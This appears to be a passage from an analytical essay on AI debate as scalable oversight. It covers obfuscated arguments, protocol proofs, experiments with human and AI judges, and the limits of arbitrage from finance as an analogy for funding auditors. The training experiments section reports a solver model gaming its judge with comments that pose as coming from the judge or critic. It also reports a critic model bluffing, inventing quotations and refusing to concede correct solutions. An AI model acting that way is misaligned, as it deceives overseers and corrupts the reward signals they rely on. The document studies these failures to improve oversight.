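| Sensitivity at each split | Runs at depth 3 | Runs at depth 6 |
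|---|---|---|
| ρ = 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| ρ = 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| ρ = 50 | 125,000 | 15.6 billion |
| Full search with 99 sub-claims per split | 970,299 | 941 billion |

If a flaw is worth 8,500 to the corrector, as in the earlier example, one chance in 64 justifies spending up to about 133 on each run. Searching all 970,299 sub-claims would be worthwhile only if each check cost less than a cent.

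The reduction in work disappears when an argument depends on every step. If a claim splits into two halves that must both be true, ρ and *q* are both 2, and the formula gives as many runs as there are steps. Splitting the same argument into 100 parts at once gives ρ = 100 and the same number of runs, so a defender can't reduce the work of checking a long chain of reasoning by dividing it differently.

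The truthful defender must also answer every sub-claim in the split correctly at each level, which comes to 297 answers in a three-level debate with 99 sub-claims per split. Under doubly-efficient debate, it would have to write out all 970,299 parts.

### A limit on what better rules can achieve

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better, even if an honest critic works with the judge, they both see the whole argument at once, and they can question the defender as much as they like. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the critic and judge still need roughly ρ<sup>*d*</sup> human judgments. For example, with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, they need at least 52 to reach the right verdict at least 90% of the time.

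The proof shows that, whatever method the checkers use to choose their questions, there is some set of answers they rarely look at, even though changing those answers would reverse the conclusion. In the example with 50 supporting papers out of 99, checkers who look at ten random papers from the 50 will miss a single false one 80% of the time. The theorem also assumes that no two questions at the bottom of the argument are the same, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

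The limit applies when human judgment is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask. Computer scientists have more powerful methods for checking ordinary programs, which translate the program into algebra and test it at values that don't correspond to any real input. These methods require access to the program's inner workings. Nobody has that kind of access to a person's judgment, and nobody can ask a person about a question that lies between two real ones. Li and colleagues think these methods are unlikely to carry over to people, but they don't rule out progress from some weaker assumption about how human judgment works. They also suggest looking for debate rules that exploit the limits on the defender's computing power.

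The same obstacle arises with a single AI system and no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof system can efficiently check every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the box, the checker has to verify them all. One of the paper's remedies is to require that the result stay the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong, so that spot checks are enough. It suggests ways to do this, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Arguments therefore still need to be stable without an opponent, although the paper has a second method for black boxes with a special algebraic structure.

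### How the two guarantees differ

Prover-estimator debate and the October 2026 protocol handle the same class of stable arguments, but the newer protocol has a stronger guarantee. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate assumes that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then finds a good response to it, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. The right response can depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways, so a developer would have to retrain the estimator repeatedly as the prover changed.

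In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, so neither can do better by being dishonest, whatever the other does. The critic's strategy is a fixed procedure: calculate the weights, object if ρ is over the limit, and otherwise sample. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they offer proofs and no training experiments.

The newer protocol's guarantee also applies to each question individually. The soundness of prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions, so a prover can be wrong on a small share of them. One of those could be whether a particular change will take down a hospital's computer system. With the newer protocol, enough repetitions will expose a false answer to any given question with high probability, though the developer still has to pay for the repetitions on that question.

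### Barnes's objection

Barnes, whose experiments revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, praised the mathematics of prover-estimator debate in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but did not think it solved the original examples. In those examples, the difficulty was telling a long honest argument from a long obfuscated one. The 2025 stability condition ruled out both, including any proof that needs every step to be correct. Under the corrected definition, a developer can allow such proofs by raising the limit on ρ, but checking them then takes about as much work as checking every step.

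Barnes wanted a protocol that accounts for what the debaters know. A sensitivity test can't distinguish the two cases that Barnes and Christiano contrasted, the primality proof and the search for factors. A proof that needs 100 lemmas and a claim that none of 100 ranges contains a factor both have ρ = 100.

Low sensitivity does not help if the argument is too deep. A dishonest defender could halve the range of possible factors of RSA-2048 each round, which keeps ρ at 2. But reaching single numbers would take about 1,000 rounds, and a critic choosing at random would have essentially no chance of reaching a factor. Barnes's criterion is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest, which depends on both the stability and the size of the argument.

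Barnes thinks obfuscation may still turn out to be rare in practice. The honest debaters in the 2019 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with Barnes and added that later scalable oversight experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau proposed testing whether AI systems can find stable arguments on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters see the proof and the judge doesn't. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like even in that setting.

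In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving treat rejection as the safe default, writing that stability is needed "for usefulness, but not for safety". If a question has no stable argument, a truthful prover may fail to earn its reward, but a dishonest one still gains nothing by lying. Barnes had never disputed that one could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, so the disagreement is over how many arguments would be left.

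### Who pays for cheaper refutation

An honest party with a correct but fragile argument is now at a disadvantage. Suppose 60 of the 99 papers support the statistical assumption, and the defender truthfully reports this clear majority. Eleven errors would be enough to overturn it, so ρ is 60/11, or about 5.5. This exceeds the limit of 4, so the defender loses at once. It would have needed 66 supporting papers to stay within the limit. The developer could raise the limit to 6, but a three-level debate would then take 216 runs instead of 64.

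An honest defender can try to find more evidence, which for an empirical question might be another study or an independent measurement. This is harder for a large software change, where one wrong function can make the whole change faulty. Some true claims may have no robust argument that the defender can find. Even if it knows such a claim is true, it can't prove it with reasonable effort, which is the problem the critic used to have.

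Repeating the debate too few times can reward lying. Suppose the true answer has only a fragile argument, while a false answer has an argument that looks robust and is three levels deep. With a limit of ρ = 4, the truthful defender loses every run, but the liar may lose only one in 64. Over 293 runs the liar is almost certain to be caught at least once, so a developer who counts a single catch as a loss removes the advantage. A developer who rewards each run separately would train the defender to give the false answer.

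The safe default also depends on what the claim is. If the defender can't establish that a software change is correct, the company can hold the release and accept the delay. But if the defender warns that the change is dangerous and has only a fragile argument, rejecting it may let the change go live. Brown-Cohen and Irving assure readers that the rules don't reward dishonesty, but the decision-maker still has to choose what to do when an honest warning fails the test.

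## Convincing the judge

Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues reduce the work needed to find flaws, but both end with a human ruling on a small claim. The corrector earns nothing unless that ruling is right and arrives in time. The probability of such a ruling, *p* in the earlier model, can be low even when the corrector knows exactly what is wrong.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a critic model can recognise an error and whether it can convince a judge of it. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. In one experiment, the critic was rewarded for classifying solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In another, it was rewarded for getting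 a weaker model, acting as judge, to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the critic could clearly tell good solutions from bad ones. The paper suggests that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its first verdict too rarely.

### Skill, attention and time

An unskilled judge may be unable to tell a real flaw from an invented one, and even a skilled judge may not reach the decisive line with only two minutes for each report.

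The side exposing an error usually needs more of the judge's attention than the side that made it. In the software example, the coding system can claim in one plausible line that the function follows the library's documentation. To refute this, the reviewer has to show which version production runs, how that version behaves differently, which inputs trigger the difference and why the tests missed it. If the judge stops reading halfway through that explanation, the original claim remains unrefuted.

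Letting the corrector write more does not necessarily help. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit on their critic, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques whether or not they were right. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

The judge in that study had to rule only on the final answer. A solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer, so a judge who accepts that a step is wrong may have to solve the problem again, which is work that debate was supposed to spare the judge.

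The theory of how much a judge must read is more encouraging. As mentioned earlier, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the judge reads 23 bits for a million-step computation. They also proved that doubling the computation's length adds only one bit. The same method works on the judge's own reasoning if one debater writes out the steps the judge would take to reach a verdict. The judge can't read much less than this, because if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20 bits.

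This count holds only if every bit is effortless to understand and every reading is correct. If judges err at random, far more judgments are needed. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of doubly-efficient debate in which the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600 in a stated probability, even when *K* is 1. This is why doubly-efficient debate needs millions of human judgments. A practical scheme could use a coarser test, since about a hundred raters are enough to measure a share to within ten percentage points, but a dishonest debater could then get away with any smaller error.

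### Early experiments with hidden passages

In the first encouraging experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading-comprehension questions about a long passage that only the debaters could see. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Debate did better, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Kenton and colleagues note, however, that debate worked with strong human debaters and not with GPT-4.

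Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate under similar conditions. Weaker judges benefited more when the debaters were stronger models, and more still when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness. But hiding the passage from the judge makes a correction unusually easy to assess, because the honest debater can quote the right line. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the gain came from retrieving evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

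### Judges that check and judges that summarise

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge who already has all the information. They used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the judge ruled on whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model defending its own answer.

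The researchers scored each judge on how well it identified both right and wrong answers, so that a judge that approved everything would do badly. In three of the five pairs, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points. These judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

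Debate helped in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the pairs where it failed, the critic had no such advantage and the judge did less checking once a critic took part. The clearest case is the judge gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. When it heard only from the answer's author, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. When there was also a critic, that share was 16% to 31%, and the model summarised the critic's disagreement instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

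In the successful pairs, critics gave the judge something it could test, such as an input on which the program fails. The study scored the verdicts but did not measure how often critics named the real fault. The judge also didn't need to read much, since leaving only one critique and no rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in these pairs.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in five experiments, without giving the debaters a hidden source. The debates covered scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants in each experiment began with a false belief about the general subject. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words.

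After reading up to 600 words of debate, participants picked the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% beforehand. Consultancy produced no improvement. The honest debater still lost more than four debates in ten, and participants who picked the true statement may not have spotted what was wrong with the false one.

Combining several people's verdicts and giving confident ones more weight raised accuracy somewhat, to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. A decision-maker could also act only on confident verdicts. Among judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were right, but they made up only 28% of the total, so most disputes would remain unresolved.

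Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the change narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding more copies of the same judge didn't fix this. In panels of three identical models, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

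### Training against a judge that does not learn

Most of these experiments measured debates between models that had already been trained. Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate, which is closer to the original proposal. This model, the solver, wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a smaller model that was no longer being trained judged them. When there was no critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

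When the same model also played a critic, the judge remained reliable much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange, and their average set the reward.

The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, because it earned a reward only to the extent that the solution lost. This incentive outweighed the researchers' instruction to act as an "honest broker" and confirm sound solutions.

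The critic's behaviour got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

### When an invented flaw pays

In the earlier model, a corrector who finds nothing stays silent. If the judge is unreliable, that corrector may do better by inventing a flaw. Suppose the judge rules correctly with probability *a*, whether the alleged flaw is real or invented. A challenge based on a real flaw succeeds with probability *a*, and one based on an invented flaw succeeds with probability 1 − *a*. As before, the reward is 10,000, the loss from a refused challenge is 5,000, and a search succeeds one time in five.

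| Judge's accuracy (*a*) | Average value of reporting a real flaw | Average value of reporting an invented flaw | Most the corrector will spend on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,500 | −3,500 | 1,700 |
| 0.7 | 5,500 | −500 | 1,100 |
| 0.6 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |

At 0.6, a corrector can earn 1,000 on average by inventing a flaw instead of searching for one. Finding a real flaw earns only 3,000 more, and a search has a one-in-five chance of finding one, so searching adds 600 on average. At 0.5, real and invented flaws pay the same, so there is no reason to search. The decision-maker would still receive plenty of challenges, but they would carry no information.

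Bluffing is profitable on average whenever the judge's accuracy *a* is below *R*/(*R* + *L*), which is two thirds in this example. A larger reward raises that threshold. If the judge's accuracy is 0.7, doubling the reward to 20,000 raises the search budget from 1,100 to 2,000, but it also gives an invented flaw an expected value of 2,500. Bounty programmes have a version of this problem when invalid reports overload their reviewers. In a zero-sum debate, *L* is close to zero, so the critic loses almost nothing by bluffing, even when the judge is good. This fits the critic's growing reluctance to concede in the training experiment.

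None of these studies tested whether a corrector who could stay out would follow this arithmetic. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side and a fixed number of turns. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with an answer, but they had to comment on every one. Kenton and colleagues' critic could learn what to write, but it couldn't decline to take part, and its reward didn't fall when it spent longer on private reasoning. The experiments mostly estimate *p* for a corrector who is already taking part. They don't measure how many correctors would take part if they had to pay for their own search.

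### Stronger systems and weaker judges

A critic must be better than the judge to be useful, but a system much stronger than its overseer is also harder to oversee. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a wargame. It expressed the gap between the overseer and the overseen system in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a given difference corresponds to given odds of winning. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

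Kenton and colleagues' experiments with a weakened judge show one way to make up for a wider gap. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool this judge faster than it had fooled the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the solver's accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that under the standard judge with a critic and no reply. The reply had not helped under the standard judge. The researchers call the improvement only tentative evidence for longer debates, because the solver used its extra turn partly to write in capital letters and accuse the critic.

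### Judging research proposals

Researchers can check a judge's verdicts against known answers in mathematics and programming, but not for research plans. For such plans, the judge can be the bottleneck even if finding objections is easy. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

*TASTE* had ten researchers score 135 proposals generated by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each. For every fifteen proposals, a researcher spent 90 minutes scoring them and an hour discussing them with a partner, or ten minutes per proposal. The whole process took about 90 hours of researchers' time, and the team kept 92 comparisons from it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper doubted that the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

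Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, hardly more than chance. Agreement reached 68% among judgments researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. The benchmark also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points out of five. On the remaining 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. A stricter count, using only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

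The best model in their August 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others did no better than chance within the margin of error. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more computation on each comparison. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

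If the judge in the example had the researchers' accuracy, a corrector would spend up to 1,310 on a search and would lose money by bluffing. If the judge had Fable 5's accuracy, the corrector would spend at most 600 and would make money by bluffing. Ordinary proposals would be even harder to judge, since the benchmark kept only pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference.

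The models judged the proposals without any arguments for or against them, and a good critic might have improved their verdicts. Some disagreements among researchers arose because one of them had misread a proposal, which a critic could correct in a sentence. Others were about how well a technique would work, and a judge may not be able to settle those until someone has done the research.

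## Risk and capital: losing money while being right

A corrector who has found a real flaw can run out of money before the judge eventually agrees. Economists have studied this problem closely in financial markets, where two prices for the same thing can show that at least one is wrong.

Arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling the same thing, or something nearly identical, for more in another. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue that almost all real arbitrage requires capital and that it is usually risky. In the textbook version, the trader needs no capital, takes no risk and earns the price difference immediately. If real trades worked like this, price differences would vanish almost as soon as they appeared.

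They give the example of two futures contracts, one traded in London and one in Frankfurt, each for German bonds with a face value of 250,000 marks. Suppose the contracts are identical, but London's costs 240,000 marks and Frankfurt's costs 245,000. An arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will make 5,000 marks once the prices meet. The two exchanges require deposits totaling 6,500 marks.

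Suppose the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 while London's stays the same. The exchange charges the arbitrageur 5,000 marks to cover the loss so far. The trade has become more attractive, since anyone who enters now will make 10,000 marks, but the first arbitrageur needs 11,500 marks to stay in it. With only 10,000, he must close the position and lose 5,000 marks on a bet that was certain to pay off.

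### Noise traders

Price gaps can widen because of noise traders, people who trade on worthless information that they believe gives them an edge. An arbitrageur who bets against them risks their opinions becoming even more extreme before they correct. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) calls this noise-trader risk and shows that it can keep a price wrong even when nobody is uncertain about what the asset will pay.

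"Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets" models two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever. One always costs 1. The other is in limited supply, so its price depends on what the next buyers will pay, and every investor has to sell after one period. Suppose the dividend is 5%, investors' risk aversion is 1 in the model's formula, and half of all investors are noise traders, who misjudge the next price by about 0.1 in either direction, with an average error of zero. The second asset's average price is then about 0.91, because everyone demands a discount for the risk that the next generation of noise traders might be pessimistic when it is time to sell.

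In this model, noise traders can earn more on average than the arbitrageurs. If they tend to be optimistic, they hold more of the risky asset and collect more of the discount that their own unpredictability creates. This is a counterexample to an older argument that noise traders could not matter for long because they would lose their money to better-informed traders.

The result depends on the model's details. In their survey *Limits of Arbitrage*, Gromb and Vayanos (2010) report later work in which the two prices become equal again if prices can't fall below zero or if investors face borrowing limits. They still regard noise-trader risk as a real obstacle for anyone who may have to sell early.

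### Three dates and other people's money

Arbitrageurs may have to sell early because most of them invest other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny study this in a model with three dates. An asset is worth 1, and its price will be 1 at date 3 whatever anyone does. Until then, pessimistic noise traders undervalue it. Arbitrageurs know the true value, but their backers don't.

There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals the total amount invested in it. At date 1, the noise traders' pessimism is 0.3, so they invest 0.7 instead of 1. The arbitrageurs have 0.2 and invest all of it. This holds the price at 0.90, and the arbitrageurs stand to gain 11% by date 3.

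At date 2, the noise traders either stop being pessimistic, and the price goes to 1, or become more pessimistic. If their pessimism deepens to 0.4, they invest only 0.6. If the arbitrageurs still had 0.2 to invest, the price would be 0.80. But they have lost money on what they already own, and their backers respond by withdrawing some of their money. In the example, the arbitrageurs' funds shrink by 1.2% for every 1% that the asset loses, with 1% coming from the loss itself and 0.2% from withdrawals. Smaller funds lower the price, which increases the loss and shrinks the funds further, until the price settles at about 0.764 and the funds at about 0.164.

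Anyone who buys at 0.764 will gain 31% by date 3, nearly three times the gain available at date 1. The arbitrageurs know this, but they have to sell about 4% of their holding to pay the departing backers.

The backers' withdrawals cause only a small part of the damage here. The table uses the same model and assumes that the arbitrageurs are fully invested at date 1.

| Fall in funds for each 1% the asset loses | Funds at date 2 | Price at date 2 | Gain from buying at date 2 and holding to date 3 |
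|---|---|---|---|
| None, because backers replace all losses | 0.200 | 0.800 | 25% |
| 1% (no withdrawals) | 0.171 | 0.771 | 30% |
| 1.2% | 0.164 | 0.764 | 31% |
| 2% | 0.120 | 0.720 | 39% |
| 3% | 0 | 0.600 | 67% |

At 1.2%, most of the fall below 0.80 comes from trading losses that nobody covers with new money. At 3%, the backers withdraw all their money, and the arbitrageurs leave the market when the asset is 40% below its true value.

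Larger errors also meet weaker resistance. At 1.2%, each extra 0.01 of pessimism at date 2 lowers the price by almost 0.014. If backers replaced all losses, the same extra pessimism would lower the price by only 0.01.

Arbitrageurs who anticipate this can keep some cash in reserve. In the example, they do so if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%. At 50%, they invest 0.174 at date 1, which leaves the price at 0.874 instead of 0.90. If pessimism then deepens, the price falls to 0.777 instead of 0.764. The possibility of a later loss therefore weakens the correction even before any loss occurs.

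Shleifer and Vishny note that responsive backers can also help correct prices. If an error shrinks gradually, the arbitrageurs' early gains attract more money, which speeds up the rest of the correction.

### Why the backers leave

The backers in this model are rational. They see a loss but not the trade behind it, so the cause could be bad luck, noise traders who have become more mistaken, or a manager who isn't very good. If they were certain of the manager's ability, the loss would suggest that the asset had become a better bargain, and they would want to invest more. Because they are uncertain, each loss also lowers their opinion of the manager.

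An arbitrageur could try to keep investors by promising to cover further losses. But one who has just lost money may be unable to honour that promise, and incompetent managers can make the same promise. Some hedge funds instead forbid withdrawals for one to three years. Shleifer and Vishny think such restrictions are uncommon because they can leave investors stuck with a bad manager.

The hedge fund Tiger shows what can happen without enough protection. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Franzoni, 2026), a set of lecture notes, recounts that Tiger refused to hold technology stocks during the boom of the late 1990s. It fell behind other funds, its investors withdrew their money, and it closed in March 2000, just as the boom ended. Hedge funds as a group had been more heavily invested in technology stocks than the market was, so few of them were correcting those prices.

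The financial crisis provides broader evidence. Franzoni summarises a study with Ben-David and Moussawi in which hedge funds cut their stock holdings by 12% in the worst quarters of 2007 and by 31% in those of 2008. Investor withdrawals and pressure from lenders statistically account for about 78% of this selling. Mutual funds, which borrow much less, sold very little.

### Four costs of correcting a price

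Gromb and Vayanos group the main costs that arbitrageurs face under four headings:

- Risk: the asset's true value may change, or noise traders may push the price further from it. An arbitrageur can cancel the risk to the true value by taking an opposite position in a perfect substitute, but few assets have one.
- Short-selling costs: to bet against an overpriced asset, an arbitrageur usually borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. If shorting one of two identical assets costs $5 a share, it can trade for up to $5 more than the other before anyone gains by correcting the difference.
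- Margin: lenders demand a deposit that covers the worst possible loss. Suppose noise traders want 1,000 shares, and the shares could turn out to be worth up to $20 more or less than expected. Arbitrageurs who sell them the shares and buy an identical asset as a hedge need $20,000 for each side of the trade, although the combined position carries no risk once both assets pay out.
- Equity capital: backers limit how much they invest and may take it back after a loss, as they do in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

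### Palm and 3Com

Short-selling costs can keep a price wrong even when the error is public knowledge. On 2 March 2000, the networking company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its hand-held computer business, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its shareholders by the end of the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share they held. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, point out that a 3Com share had to be worth at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share, because a 3Com shareholder would get the Palm shares and keep a stake in everything else 3Com owned.

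Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day of trading. At the exact ratio of 1.525 Palm shares per 3Com share, a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145, but it fell from $104.13 to $81.81. These prices implied a value of about −$63 a share, or −$22 billion in total, for the rest of 3Com, even though the company was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the discrepancy the next day, but it lasted about two months.

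An arbitrageur could have bought 3Com, sold Palm short and waited for 3Com to hand out its Palm shares. The main difficulty was borrowing Palm shares to sell. Most large holders had agreed not to lend theirs immediately, and brokers are poorly set up to lend ordinary investors' shares. Short sales equaled 19.4% of the publicly traded shares when the exchange first reported them, rose to 44.9% a month later and peaked at 147.6% in July. The figure can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The pricing error shrank as more borrowed shares reached the market.

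Those who could borrow the shares paid a high fee, 35% a year in July 2000 according to one study. Lamont and Thaler estimated the full cost from options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price. A combination of options can reproduce a short sale without any borrowing. On 17 March, Palm traded at $55.25, but a trader could use options expiring in May to sell it, in effect, for only $47.55. Accepting that price meant giving up 14% to avoid two months of borrowing, which is equivalent to about 119% a year. The lending fee was probably only part of this cost, because short sellers also had to find a lender, pay larger deposits if Palm rose, and accept that the lender could demand the shares back at any time.

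These costs left almost no profit. When Lamont and Thaler replaced Palm's share price with the one implied by six-month options, the implied value of the rest of 3Com rose from −$16.26 to $1.56 a share. Options occasionally offered real bargains, and Lamont made money trading on some of them, but the opportunities were probably small.

High costs explain why arbitrageurs did not correct Palm's share price, but not why anyone paid it. Investors held as much as $2.5 billion of Palm shares when they could have got the same shares for less by buying 3Com. Lamont and Thaler call such buyers irrational or badly informed.

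Palm was not the only case: in a sample of 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000, six clearly gave the rest of the parent company a negative value. Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford studied a broader set of 82 such cases between 1985 and 2000. According to Franzoni's summary, about 30% never corrected in the expected way, often because one of the firms was bought or went bankrupt. The average wait was 236 days, and the longest was 2,796. Even with 16 years of data, an arbitrageur could not be confident that betting on a correction was profitable, and Mitchell and colleagues thought this uncertainty held back more capital than any other obstacle.

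### Ideas that arbitrageurs keep to themselves

An arbitrageur who explains a trade to a bank to get funding risks losing the idea, because a bank that understands the trade can make it alone and nobody can patent a trading idea. Kondo and Papanikolaou, in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, model a bank that is tempted to steal such ideas but will lose future business if it does.

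Suppose that future business is worth $10 million to the bank. An arbitrageur can safely show it an idea that would earn the bank $5 million if stolen, but not one that would earn it $20 million. Arbitrageurs therefore keep their best ideas secret and trade them with too little money, so the largest errors are corrected least. Competition between banks makes this worse because each bank earns less from the relationship and so has less to lose by cheating.

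Arbitrageurs may also leave a known error uncorrected to avoid helping rivals. *Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage* (Makarov and Plantin, 2012) models arbitrageurs who together have enough money to take every opportunity, but who can each hold only one at a time. An arbitrageur who has found two could sell a position to a rival with spare money, but would have to explain it, and the rival would learn how to find similar opportunities. If the future competition would cost more than the sale brings in, the arbitrageur stays silent and the error remains.

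This secrecy mainly affects methods that work repeatedly. Someone with a one-off idea gains by publicising it, because other traders will push the price in the right direction and they have no future advantage to lose.

### How much these limits explain

The theory predicts that prices will be most wrong where correcting them is riskiest. Brav, Heaton and Li tested this in *The Limits of the Limits of Arbitrage* (2010) by comparing stocks whose prices move a lot for company-specific reasons, which makes them hard to hedge, with steadier stocks. They found larger errors among the riskier stocks when the stocks appeared overvalued, but not when they appeared undervalued.

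This fits poorly with Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which the asset is undervalued. One possible explanation is that the difficulty of short selling matters more than risk, since investors can correct an undervalued price simply by buying. *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma, 2020) provides more direct evidence on short selling. A US pilot programme had relaxed short-selling restrictions for a nearly random group of stocks, and eleven well-known patterns of apparent mispricing became weaker in that group.

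Arbitrageurs can also find ways around the limits. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes small traders who spend heavily on investigating overvalued companies and then publish credible evidence. They have too little money to move the price themselves, but they still correct it and make a profit, even where short selling is severely restricted.

Shleifer and Vishny anticipated some of these objections. They accepted that backers may be slow to withdraw, that a diversified fund won't lose on everything at once, and that arbitrageurs with independent money can step in when others have to sell. They expected the limits of arbitrage to matter most in extreme conditions and for new opportunities that few people understand.

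### Auditors who depend on a budget

In AI oversight, the closest counterpart to a fund manager is an auditor, human or AI, paid by people who can't judge its work. If it issues many warnings and none is confirmed, its funders may cut its budget even if the warnings are right. This argument is by analogy, because the evidence on withdrawals comes from investment funds.

Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that an auditor is competent. The faults take a long time to show up, so each warning from a competent auditor has only a 20% chance of being confirmed before the next budget decision, compared with 5% for an incompetent auditor. If ten independent warnings go unconfirmed, the funder should lower its estimate that the auditor is competent to about 42%. It would then be reasonable for the funder to move the money elsewhere, even though all ten warnings may have been correct.

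The prospect of cuts would also affect which faults the auditor looks for. In the earlier model, a corrector who stands to gain 10,000 or lose 5,000 needs at least a one-in-three chance of convincing the judge in time. If each failed warning also costs the auditor 10,000 in future funding, the total loss rises to 15,000 and the required chance to 60%. With a 70% chance of convincing the judge in time, the most the auditor would spend on a search falls from 1,100 to 500.

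The parallel is weaker when the auditor can demonstrate the fault. The backers in Shleifer and Vishny's model see only returns, but an auditor who finds an input that crashes a program can give it to the funder to run. The danger is greater when the auditor warns of rare failures or flawed research plans, which the funder can't test. In the finance model, the asset's true value is certain to be revealed at date 3, but an AI system with a rare fault may be retired before the fault causes a failure.

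An auditor also has no position that loses value as others become more confident in a faulty system. Correction would weaken in the way the model predicts only if the funder counted that confidence against the auditor. This could happen if each month without an incident made the system look safer and the auditor look more alarmist.

The finance model suggests two ways to protect a competent auditor. The funder could commit the budget for several years, at the risk of being stuck with a bad auditor. It could also test the auditor on systems with known faults, which would provide evidence of the auditor's ability besides the record of confirmed warnings.

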